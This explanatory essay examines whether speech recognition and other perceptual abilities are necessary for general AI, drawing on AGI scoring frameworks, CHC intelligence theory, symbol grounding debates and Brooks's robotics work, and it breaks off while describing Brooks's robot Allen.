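# Are perceptual tasks such as speech recognition necessary milestones on the way to general AI?

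## What it means for a task to be a necessary milestone

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed since the field began about whether a machine has to see, hear or recognise speech before it can be generally intelligent. Alan Turing raised the question at the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in every purely intellectual field and asked where to start. He wrote that many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. The alternative was to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which approach was right and thought researchers should try both.

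Most researchers now call the goal artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general AI, meaning an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can, but definitions differ. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that could replace a human mind in practically any operation. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001, for a book that emphasized solving problems the system did not know about when it was built. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Whether a system needs hearing to qualify depends on the definition. A machine that cannot follow a phone call fails Gubrud's because it could not replace a person in office work that involves calls, whereas the book's definition does not mention the senses.

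### Speech recognition and word error rate

A perceptual task involves extracting information from sound, images or other sensory signals. Speech recognition is the perceptual task of turning spoken audio into the matching sequence of written words. In *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) distinguish this from the harder task of understanding what someone said. Speech understanding means responding correctly to what a speaker meant, whether or not every word was heard. A guest at a loud party can miss half of "could you get the door?" and still open the door, while a dictation program can transcribe all five words correctly without recognizing them as a request.

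Researchers score recognisers by word error rate. They line up the machine's transcript with a correct one, find the smallest number of single-word changes that turns one into the other, and divide:

Word error rate = 100% × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ (words in the correct transcript)

Suppose a speaker says "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine writes "the cat sat on mat today". It has deleted the second "the" and inserted "today", which makes two errors in six spoken words, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33%. Because insertions count, the rate can pass 100%. If the speaker says "no" and the machine writes "I don't know", one substitution and two insertions on a single word give a rate of 300%. Jurafsky and Martin give a real example from a collection of family phone calls, in which "left the portable phone upstairs" was transcribed as "love to portable form of stores".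 The whole utterance had 13 words and ten errors, a rate of 76.9%.

The best-known weakness of word error rate is that it counts every word equally. If a system drops "not" from "do not open the valve", the error rate is only 20%, but the meaning is reversed. Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers generally would like a measure that gives more weight to a word like "Tuesday" than to a word like "of", but have found it hard to agree on one that suits every use.

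The error rate also depends heavily on who is speaking and where. In results from around 2023–24 collected by Jurafsky and Martin, it is 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% on phone calls between strangers, 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones, and 51.2% on Swahili. Telling "yes" from "no" is also a speech recognition task, and engineers solved it long ago. So anyone who calls speech recognition a milestone has to specify which speech and what error rate before asking whether machines have reached it.

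### Four claims in one phrase

A milestone is a task whose achievement people take to mark progress towards general AI. Calling speech recognition a *necessary* milestone could mean any of four claims, and evidence can refute one without refuting the others.

The claim may be that speech recognition is, by definition, a component of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues count perception among ten faculties of cognition, and they include splitting sound into words and understanding speech as parts of perception. They argue that a system that lags behind people in any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* uses a score with ten equally weighted components, so a machine that gets zero on one and full marks on the rest scores 90%.

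If a task is necessary because the definition of general AI includes it, no test of a machine can refute the claim, since a machine that can't do the task fails the definition whatever else it can do. The evidence against such a claim comes from how people already use the term "general intelligence". Someone born deaf has never recognised speech by ear, yet few would now deny that person general intelligence. A definition that requires hearing therefore holds machines to a stricter standard than people. Burnell and colleagues allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

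A prerequisite is an ability that a system must have, or must once have had, to acquire general intelligence. Calling speech recognition a prerequisite is a claim about how general intelligence develops, and a single generally intelligent system that never could recognise speech would disprove it. A person who goes deaf at forty is not a counterexample, because they may have needed hearing in childhood to develop general intelligence.

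*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes that experts map AI milestones and connect them with arrows. Such a map can distinguish abilities that are necessary for further progress from those that only help. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B, but experts can also use it in the stricter sense that B cannot advance without A. Cremer and Whittlestone call a milestone a bottleneck when all progress beyond some point depends on it and there is no way around it. Speech recognition is a prerequisite for general AI only if it is a bottleneck in this sense.

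Confirming that a task is a necessary milestone is much harder than refuting it. If the first general AI recognizes speech well, that would be equally consistent with speech recognition being necessary and with developers having added it because customers like to talk. To tell which is true, someone would have to train the same system without audio and test whether it was less capable at everything else.

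Often people mean something weaker, that speech recognition is an indicator: its appearance is evidence that general AI is nearer, without general AI requiring it. Probability makes this exact. Let G stand for "general AI arrives within ten years" and M for "machines recognise speech as well as people do". M is an indicator of G if M is likelier when G is true than when it is false. Take a forecaster who gives G a 10% chance, and who thinks M would have happened by now with probability 90% if G is true and 30% if it is not. When M happens, the forecaster's probability for G becomes

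(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

and so rises from 10% to 25%. Had the two conditional probabilities been equal, it would have stayed at 10%. That equality is what a critic has to show, for instance by pointing out that engineers reached M with a method that works for nothing else. A generally able system that cannot hear refutes the prerequisite and leaves the indicator untouched, because the forecaster had already allowed one chance in ten that general AI would be close with no good speech recogniser in sight. Nor does one disappointment settle much. AI has only one history, and nobody can rerun it to count how often M came before G.

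Progress on a task can indicate progress toward general AI without contributing to it. Cremer and Whittlestone remark that many-layered neural networks and the standard procedure for training them arguably enabled unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. On that account, better speech recognition in those years was a symptom of methods that were helping everywhere. When they tried out their own method on interviews with 25 experts, they picked three abilities as early warnings of machine intelligence at the level of an average adult: flexible memory, the ability to reason with things one cannot observe, and a way of representing information in separable parts. Speech recognition was not among them. However, they drew the map behind these choices by themselves and call it far from definitive.

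The indicators that AI researchers watch today are mostly signs of progress rather than components of general intelligence. The interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked what evidence would considerably change people's views, and coding ability came up eight times in the 22 conversations on the question. One participant wanted to see 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. Coding may be a good sign of where AI is heading, but hardly anyone would consider it a component of general intelligence, since most people cannot program. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to use such signs for continuing assessment and warns against treating them as triggers for a fixed response.

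The remaining claim is that a task such as speech recognition is a research stepping stone, meaning that studying it yields methods, data or money that later help to build general AI. This can be true even if nobody solves the task and the finished system can't do it. Historians could refute the claim by tracing the methods inside capable systems to their origins and finding that speech research supplied none of them, or that other fields would have supplied them just as soon. The second finding requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, so disputes of this sort are seldom fully resolved.

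Turing's own proposal comes closest to treating hearing as a stepping stone. In the imitation game, his test for a thinking machine, an interrogator questions hidden players, ideally by teleprinter, and may not see, touch or hear them. Turing wanted to draw a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. A machine that could not hear could pass, so hearing was not a component of what he was testing for. He did not make it a prerequisite either, since he offered chess as another place to start and noted in passing that Helen Keller had learned without sight or hearing.

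### The converse claim: AI-complete tasks

The claim that general AI needs speech recognition is easy to confuse with its converse, that speech recognition needs general AI. A generally able system that cannot recognise speech would refute the first claim, while a system that recognises speech as well as people do but is good for little else would refute the second. Either claim can be true without the other, and if both are false, neither ability requires the other.

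Researchers call a task AI-complete if only a system with general intelligence can solve it fully. The entry *AI-complete* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives as examples seeing and using language as well as a human does. As evidence, it cites the failure of every attempt up to 2003, which it attributes to the amount of context and intelligence these problems seemed to require. It derives the term from "NP-complete", which describes computational problems related so that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. The analogy is loose, because mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete, but nobody has a comparable proof for seeing or talking.

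Stuart Shapiro's *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article that goes back to 1991, defines "AI-complete" more strictly: solving an AI-complete area is equivalent to solving all of AI. Equivalence requires each to imply the other, but Shapiro does not always argue for both directions. He calls knowledge representation and reasoning both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. For vision, he argues only that interpreting images correctly implies general intelligence, and only if "interpreting" is taken broadly enough. He lists natural language as AI-complete because understanding it takes encyclopedic knowledge. He leaves speech recognition off the list and places it in the neighbouring field of computational linguistics. By his reasoning, understanding speech is AI-complete, but whether transcribing it is AI-complete depends on how much understanding it takes to get the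 words right.

An AI-complete task makes a poor milestone. Machines can master it only once general AI exists, so their success at it can't give early warning of general AI.

In *Rest in Peas*, the journalist Robert Fortner (2010) described a reversal in the expected relationship between speech recognition and artificial intelligence. Citing Turing's sentence about sense organs, he wrote that speech recognition was originally going to lead to artificial intelligence, but sixty years later artificial intelligence had become a prerequisite for understanding speech: "We have neither the chicken nor the egg." The article first appeared on Fortner's own blog, and the line became more widely known than the article, partly because the programmer Simon Willison quoted it on his weblog on 4 May 2010.

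Fortner left out the chess half of Turing's paragraph and Turing's admission that he did not know the answer, and so turned one of two suggestions into a failed forecast. The chicken and the egg are also different kinds of claim. The first, that speech work would lead to AI, treats speech as a stepping stone. The second, that understanding speech requires AI, is a claim of AI-completeness, which the engineer John Pierce had already made in a 1969 letter. Taken strictly, the two conflict, since a task that requires general AI cannot be solved first and then lead to it. But abilities come in degrees, and a small improvement in one can help improve the other, which is presumably how children develop both. Work on the task can also be useful long before anyone completes it.

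As evidence, Fortner reported that accuracy on conversational speech had plateaued at about 80% in 2001, compared with as much as 98% for people, and that more data and computing power had made no difference. Speech technologists objected at once that he had treated different tasks as one. Jeff Foley of the speech company Nuance answered, in a comment that kmaclean (2010) copied to the VoxForge speech project's forum, that any discussion of speech recognition is useless without defining the task. Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, replied in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* that tuned systems reached the high 90s on constrained tasks. He added that the field was building useful tools and had never set out to build the talking computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

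Both objections are fair, but neither addresses the weak step in Fortner's argument. A plateau shows only that one family of methods has stopped improving, so something short of general intelligence might still get past it. In this case the plateau did not last. Fortner had declared progress on conversational speech over, but Jurafsky and Martin give an error rate of 5.8% for phone calls between strangers.

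## The view that perception is a component of general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* argues that any list of the parts of general intelligence has to start from what people can do, because people are the only agreed example of it. The paper adds that human cognition consists of many distinct abilities that evolution honed and that together let people adapt. Hearing and sight are among these abilities, so anyone who leaves hearing off the list needs a reason. It isn't enough to say that machines can manage without hearing, because people still disagree about whether any machine is generally intelligent.

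A list of human abilities has other advantages. Psychologists drew it up for their own purposes, so AI researchers cannot easily revise it each time a machine does something new. Testing the abilities one by one also exposes workarounds, which *A Definition of AGI* calls "capability contortions". For example, a model with no lasting memory can seem to remember a project if someone pastes in all the earlier documents every time.

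What counts as a workaround is less clear for speech. Suppose a text-only model answers questions about a phone call after a separate program has transcribed it. One could say that the model itself cannot recognize speech. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including the transcriber, reasoning that the human brain has modules too. Under their approach, a developer can supply a missing perceptual ability by adding a separate program.

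### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

*A Definition of AGI* takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is a classification of mental abilities that researchers built up by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns in test scores. Suppose a thousand people take forty tests. Researchers calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates, then look for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would produce those correlations. People who are good at telling similar words apart may also be good at following speech through noise, more so than their vocabulary or arithmetic would predict. In that case the two tests share a factor, and researchers might label it auditory processing. In one common form of the model, each person's score on a test is a sum:

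test score = (a × general ability) + (b × broad ability) + (a remainder peculiar to the test)

Researchers call a and b loadings. When all the scores are standardized and the factors are independent, the square of a loading is the share of the differences between people that the factor accounts for.

Carroll's 1993 survey of such studies arranged abilities in three layers. *Giftedness* describes these as general intelligence, or g, at the top, eight broad abilities in the middle and more than 70 specific ones at the bottom. The eight include visual and auditory perception. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) reports a later analysis, which McGrew began with Carroll in 2003 and finished in 2022. It covered 46 tests taken by 1,618 Americans aged 14 to 19 and found one general factor and ten broad ones, again including visual and auditory processing.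 Loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.25 to 0.86, so g accounted for between 6% and 74% of the differences in scores on a given test. The tests with the highest loadings mostly measured acquired knowledge and reasoning.

This is good evidence that hearing is a distinct human ability, but it does not show that other abilities depend on it. Factors describe how people differ, and a separate auditory factor appears only because people with the same general ability differ in how well they process sound. If anything, this suggests that hearing can vary while other abilities stay the same. McGrew reports that Carroll valued factor analysis mainly for this kind of negative finding. When two abilities fell on different factors, Carroll took it as a sign that different processes underlay them. He was much more cautious about inferring a shared process from a correlation.

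The three founders of CHC theory, Cattell, Horn and Carroll, never agreed on one theory. The test author Richard Woodcock brokered the joint name in 1999 for practical reasons, and McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural. Carroll put g at the top, while Horn thought it was a statistical abstraction that matched no real mechanism in the brain. Cattell's view is the most relevant to perception. He recognised a few general capacities, such as reasoning, memory and speed, that take part in almost every mental task. He classed vision, hearing and the other senses separately as "provincial powers", meaning that they were local rather than general.

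Other critics doubt the middle layer, which includes hearing. A group around the psychologist Gary Canivez argues that scores for the broad abilities are unreliable for individuals and add very little to an overall IQ score. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* objects that the group's statistical model assumes a dominant general factor from the start. Critics have also called the evidence circular, because test publishers designed their tests around the theory and then used the results to confirm it. McGrew accepts that this complaint was fair in the early years but considers it out of date. He cites an analysis of six test batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the theory's classification of 65 of 66 tests.

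A more serious problem with copying the list into a definition of machine intelligence is that the factors describe a population, while a machine is a single system. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* tested whether the population pattern also holds within one person. Researchers had 101 young adults do the same nine tasks on 100 occasions over six months to see which of each person's abilities rose and fell together. The patterns varied from person to person and differed greatly from the usual pattern between people, and g was much less prominent. Nine tasks are too few to revise the list of human abilities, but the result weakens the inference from "people's scores divide up this way" to "a mind has these parts".

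The list itself is also unsettled. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes a recent version with 17 broad abilities, three of which, including touch, are unconfirmed, and reports that leading experts think there may be as many as 20. CHC theory is useful as a taxonomy, and *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* uses it this way, to sort tests into types without explaining how the skills develop. An evaluator can use a taxonomy to choose which abilities to test, but not to determine which of them a mind could do without.

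### Four points out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), whose lead author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, turns the theory into a score from 0 to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Its ten domains, worth 10% each, are general knowledge, literacy, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, three kinds of memory (holding information in mind, storing it for the long term and retrieving it), visual processing, auditory processing and speed. The 10% for auditory processing consists of speech recognition (4%), the quality of the system's own voice (3%), and telling speech sounds apart, keeping a rhythm and judging simple music (1% each).

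A system earns 2% for transcribing clean recordings as accurately as people do and another 2% for doing the same with noisy ones. The tests use LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings, and require a word error rate below 5.83% on its easier part and below 12.69% on its harder part. Very strong accents, singing and obscure jargon are excluded. These demands are modest, since recognisers were already well below the first threshold on clearly read audiobooks in the 2023–24 results collected by Jurafsky and Martin. They still struggled with recordings of dinner parties, however, and *A Definition of AGI* describes noisy audio as including pub noise, traffic and several people talking. It also generally treats passing a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, so a strict examiner could withhold points that the LibriSpeech figures alone would earn.

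OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0 out of 10 on both auditory and visual processing and 27% overall. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 6 on auditory processing, 4 on visual processing and 57% overall (58% in the first version of the paper). In auditory processing, it earned full marks for speech recognition and two of the three points for voice, but none for rhythm, music or telling speech sounds apart. In vision, it earned half the points for perceiving images and video, two of the three for generating them, and none for visual reasoning or for searching a crowded picture.

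Hearing and vision account for a third of the 30-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-4 scored zero in both because, as tested, it could not take in sound or images. The two sides disagree about whether those ten points measure progress towards general intelligence or the addition of a microphone and a camera. Developers have since released stronger models, but as of August 2026 the project's website gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the figures describe the state of AI in 2025.

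*A Definition of AGI* explains why a weak domain matters by comparing intelligence to an engine. An artificial mind, like an engine, is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components", so improving the other parts cannot make up for a broken one. The main example is long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero. A system that forgets everything between sessions has to relearn any task each time.

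The analogy works less well for hearing. Bad memory interferes with nearly everything a worker does over a week, but deafness directly interferes only with tasks that involve sound. *A Definition of AGI* says that the abilities it lists depend on one another, but its example involving hearing is following a movie, which is itself a task with sound. To show that a lack of hearing weakens the whole engine, one would need evidence that a system that can't hear reasons, plans or learns worse on tasks that contain no sound.

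The scoring also fits badly with the engine analogy, because adding up points lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the result a "flat checklist", in which a system with 90% on processing speed and 0% on memory storage still gets nine points for speed. *A Definition of AGI* concedes that its total can mislead for this reason and recommends publishing each domain's score alongside it.

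Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind in March 2026, do not combine scores into a total. They propose giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a large sample of people, representative of adults with at least a secondary education, and reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms on each of ten faculties. In their view, a system below the median person on any faculty has a significant weakness. They soften this standard for perception in a footnote, where they allow that a system may not need every sense. They add only that each extra sense probably brings some benefit.

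Burnell and colleagues also count text as a modality, alongside vision and hearing. People take in text only through another sense, by looking at print or feeling braille, whereas a language model receives it directly as a series of word fragments converted into numbers. They admit that people have no equivalent ability. At a minimum, they say, a general AI should understand a text as well as a person who reads it.

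Under this scheme, a text-only model has one kind of perception and lacks others. Its overall score for perception depends on how the evaluator combines its results on text, images and sound. Burnell and colleagues leave that choice open, mentioning both simple aggregation of the task scores and a more elaborate statistical model of ability. Their framework therefore requires perception but does not settle whether a system must be able to hear.

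### How the averaging rule makes a component necessary

Anyone who combines several abilities into one number has to decide how far strength in one may make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much depends on this choice by using the generalised mean, a formula that contains the familiar kinds of average as special cases. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

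M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n]^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how much the evaluator lets high scores compensate for low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, which *A Definition of AGI* uses. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest score.

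Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and 10% in the tenth, say hearing. The arithmetic mean is (900 + 10) ÷ 10 = 91%. The geometric mean is the tenth root of 100⁹ × 10, or 79%. The harmonic mean is 10 ÷ (9/100 + 1/10), or 53%. The table also shows the results if the system cannot hear at all, and the hearing score it would need to reach a pass mark of 85%.

| Rule | p | Total with hearing at 10% | Total with hearing at 0% | Hearing score needed for a total of 85% |
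|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 91% | 90% | 0% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 79% | 0% | 20% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 53% | 0% | 36% |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 10% | 0% | 85% |

With the arithmetic mean and this pass mark, hearing is not necessary. With any of the other rules it is, and the amount required rises from 20% to 85%, even though only the rule changes from row to row.

Requiring a passing average and requiring a pass on every ability amount to the same thing only if the pass mark is 100%, since an average can't reach 100% unless every score does. *A Definition of AGI* sets the mark for AGI at 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore interprets the definition as requiring parity with a well-educated adult across the full profile of abilities. On that reading, speech recognition is strictly necessary, but so are keeping a rhythm and judging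 which of two notes is higher. Few people would refuse to call an AI general because it lacked those last two abilities.

Fourati argues that real generality requires adequate competence in every essential domain. He averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 to avoid picking a single one. With the first version's scores, averaging lowers GPT-5 from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. He points out that 24% is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But the two percentages are on unrelated scales, so their closeness proves little.

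The 24% also depends on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth and gets a geometric mean of 16%. A floor of 1% would have given 39%, and one trillionth would have given 4%. The direction of his correction is sound, since GPT-5's abilities were very uneven, but the exact figure means little.

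Fourati goes too far when he applies the same reasoning within each domain. GPT-5 had full marks for speech recognition but zeros for speech sounds, rhythm and music, so a geometric mean lowers its auditory score from 60% to nearly zero. He takes this as a sign that the published scores are inflated. But the same calculation would give almost no auditory ability to a person who followed every conversation but had no sense of rhythm. Such a strict rule is reasonable only if every ability on the list is essential, and a long list will always include some that aren't.

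Weights matter as much as the averaging rule. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, start from the same CHC theory and arrive at a very different balance. They built their framework, published in April 2026, to assess claims about Centaur, a language model trained to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. It measures how plausible a system is as a model of the human mind, and they do not offer it as a test for AGI. One part of it is a generality score:

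generality = 0.5 × (average of four cognitive domains) + 0.5 × (sensory and motor ability)

The four cognitive domains are quantitative knowledge, reasoning, visual processing and language. A system with full marks on all four but no touch, smell or bodily movement gets 50%, as does a robot that moves and feels like a person but cannot count, reason, see or use language. Da Pelo and colleagues justify the weighting with evidence that the body is central to human cognition. That evidence supports giving the body some weight, but not half the total score.

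*A Definition of AGI* gives no points for touch or movement, on the grounds that it measures the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". It treats hearing as a separate domain, whereas LAPITHS includes hearing under language. Both schemes are presented as following the example of human intelligence, and both cite the same theory of it.

### A deaf adult on the scale

The human example of general intelligence includes people who cannot hear. On the scale in *A Definition of AGI*, a professor who has been completely deaf since birth but has full marks on everything that does not involve sound would lose at least 6 points. Speech recognition accounts for 4 of these, and auditory working memory, which means holding sounds and utterances in mind and changing them, accounts for 2. A strict examiner would deduct 4 more for speech sounds, rhythm, music and a memory test that pairs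 a stream of images with a stream of sounds. If the professor signed and did not speak, they could also lose the 3 points for voice, which would bring the total to 87%.

Fourati's measure gives such a person a far lower score. Someone with 100% in nine domains and zero in auditory processing would have a geometric mean of zero, or 25% with his floor of one millionth. Averaged over his range of p, the score would be about 38%. It is hard to believe that losing one sense removes more than half of a person's general intelligence, so a strict averaging rule is defensible only if hearing is not on the list of essential domains.

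Even on the milder scale, a machine with exactly the professor's abilities would fail the test for AGI. It would still meet the informal definition of AGI that the test is built on, because the professor is a well-educated adult. The scale also omits the skills that deaf people use instead of hearing, although *Intelligence across humans and machines* lists knowledge of signing and skill in lip-reading among CHC theory's narrow abilities.

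The reason given for leaving out touch and movement, that the quality of sensors is irrelevant to the mind, also applies to deafness. Deafness is usually a fault in the ear or the nerve that leads from it, so by this reasoning the professor should lose no points for it. Neither should GPT-4, which scored zero because it could not receive sound. A defender could answer that the auditory tests measure what a mind does with sound once it arrives, such as separating a voice from traffic. That is a real mental ability, but a test that plays recordings cannot distinguish a mind that lacks it from one that never received the sound.

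The best reply to these objections is that the scale describes a target for machines and was never meant to rank people. *A Definition of AGI* says that 100% represents a highly proficient individual who has mastered every tested ability, which many educated adults have not. The scale therefore doesn't imply that the professor is 87% intelligent. A target can reasonably include hearing, because people will want general AI to take calls, sit in on meetings and notice a smoke alarm. Developers can also use a low auditory score to identify what to fix.

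This is a fair defence of the scale, but it gives up part of the original argument, which was that general intelligence has these parts because humans, the only beings known to have it, have them. Some generally intelligent people are deaf. If the defence treats them as irrelevant, hearing is on the list because the test's designers want it there. Someone who wants a machine only to prove theorems or run a laboratory by text could then leave hearing out without being wrong about what intelligence is.

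Those who want to keep arguing from the human case could require only what deaf and hearing adults share, which is some channel for taking in language and events. The DeepMind footnote comes close to this. Perception would still be a component of general intelligence, and speech recognition would be one of several ways to meet the requirement. If text counts as a modality, as Burnell and colleagues propose, a model that has never received a sound or an image may also meet it.

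## The view that thought must be built on perception and action

Some researchers hold that thought grows out of perception and action, which makes perception a prerequisite for general intelligence. They deny that a model trained only on text has any real contact with the world. One version of this view is that without senses, a machine's words are not about anything. The other is that without senses, a machine will fail at tasks that people manage. Observing what machines can do could refute the claim about ability, but not the claim about meaning.

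### The symbol grounding problem

The claim about meaning owes most to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each word is defined by other unknown words, which are defined by still more, in what he calls a merry-go-round. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks someone learning Chinese as a first language could not, even with all of Chinese literature available, and that a program that handles symbols purely by their shapes is in the same position.

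Harnad's argument has four premises. First, a purely symbolic program follows rules that refer only to the shapes of its symbols. Second, relating one meaningless symbol to others does not give it meaning for the program, although a human reader can interpret it. Third, some symbols must therefore get their meaning from something that is not a symbol, which Harnad takes to be sensory experience. Fourth, thinking requires symbols that mean something to the thinker. If all four are true, a machine cannot think until some of its symbols are connected to things it can perceive.

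Harnad also sketched how the connection could work. A system keeps sensory copies of the shapes horses cast on the eye, which let it judge how alike two views are. It then learns which features separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested a neural network for this step. Once the system can reliably name horses and stripes, it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise a zebra at first sight. So only the elementary words need direct grounding. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, puts the minimum at around 1,000 words, after which definitions alone could ground the rest of a dictionary.

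Turing's imitation game cannot show whether a machine's thought is built on perception and action, because players exchange only text. Harnad calls this pen-pal performance and proposes a Total Turing Test, in which the candidate must also see, handle, name and describe real objects as a person would. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a conversation with ChatGPT, he labels the text-only version T2 and the robotic version T3. A machine that talked fluently about apples but could not pick one out of a bowl would pass T2 and fail T3. Harnad considers passing T3 good evidence that a machine's words are grounded. Failing it would prove less, since many people could not do everything the test requires.

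*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls Harnad's symbol grounding problem ill-posed because it inherits the assumption that a mind is a system of formal symbols. The paper also mentions one by Luc Steels whose title says the problem has been solved. But *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is ungrounded.

### Whether text inherits grounding from its authors

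In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accept that words need a connection to the world, but argue that text can supply one. They discuss a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and starts answering in their place. The octopus has never come across a coconut on land, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways. A language model converts words into lists of numbers (vectors) and seems to be in the same position as the octopus.

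Coelho Mollo and Millière reply with a theory of representation that philosophers developed for animals. On this theory, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution or learning favoured the state for carrying that information. Certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges, for instance, because evolution favoured cells that respond to edges.

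Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their statements about it still refer to it because a chain of testimony connects them to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as one more link in such a chain. Selection comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train chatbots to give accurate answers. Accuracy depends on how things are, so this training favours internal states that track the facts.

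More tentatively, they argue that learning to predict text is sometimes enough by itself. A network that learned only to predict moves in the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board. When researchers changed a piece in that record, the network's predictions changed to match.

If this is right, a machine's words can refer to things even if it has no senses or body. Senses would not guarantee reference, since a model trained on images might represent only patterns of pixels. In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that language models differ substantially from living things because they depend completely on human intermediaries.

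Harnad agrees that most words get their meaning through other words, but replies that some must get it in another way. A blind person who learns about colour from sighted people connects what they say with her own direct experience, and so did Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear. A text-only model has no experience of its own to connect words with.

This weakens the uranium example, because people who talk about uranium have at least handled other metals and stones. But Harnad also has to explain why a chain of causes that runs through light and an eye can ground a word when one that runs through a writer cannot. In 1990 he held that a sensory copy of a horse, like a camera image, does not mean "horse" and is connected to horses only causally. He answers that a grounded speaker can recognise and handle the things that words name. People do differ from text-only models in this way,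 but his answer comes close to defining grounding as a sensory and motor skill. Under that definition, nothing a model did with text could count as evidence of grounding.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the reply for a different reason. He holds that organisms achieve grounding through encounters with a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with this grounding but does not create it. On this view, adding a camera or microphone to a machine would not obviously help, because the machine would still not be an organism.

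In a footnote to the 1990 paper, Harnad says that grounding is strictly a problem only for people who want to model the mind. If symbols alone produced all the intelligent performance that AI researchers wanted, they would have no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. General AI is also a matter of performance, so Harnad's argument makes perception a prerequisite for it only if machines without grounding will eventually fail at some cognitive tasks that people can do. He suspected that they would, especially in robotics and machine vision.

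### Brooks's robots and Moravec's paradox

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed the physical grounding hypothesis in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). It holds that a system can be intelligent only if its representations are grounded in the physical world. The system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals in physical action. Typed input does not count, so the hypothesis would rule out every text-only model.

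Brooks based his argument on the history of life. By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago, and people in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He concluded that sensing and moving well enough to survive were the hard part, because they took evolution most of that time, and that language and reason are "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". A 1991 paper repeated the argument. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Brooks advised researchers to build up a system's abilities step by step and run it in the real world at each stage.

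Elapsed time is a poor measure of difficulty, though. About 84% of the time on Brooks's chart had passed before the first fish. If longer times meant harder problems, a working cell would be harder to achieve than sight, yet nobody concludes that AI researchers should begin with cells. Evolution also had to build on existing organisms, whereas engineers can start from what people have already written down.

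Brooks anticipated part of this objection. Someone might say, he wrote, that symbols were the key invention, since progress was rapid once they existed, and that AI researchers can therefore skip the earlier stages. He replied that mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. His first robot, Allen, had three layers of control, each linking sensing directly to movement:

- The lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, so that Allen avoided both furniture and people.
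- The next layer chose a random direction every ten seconds or so, which made it wander.
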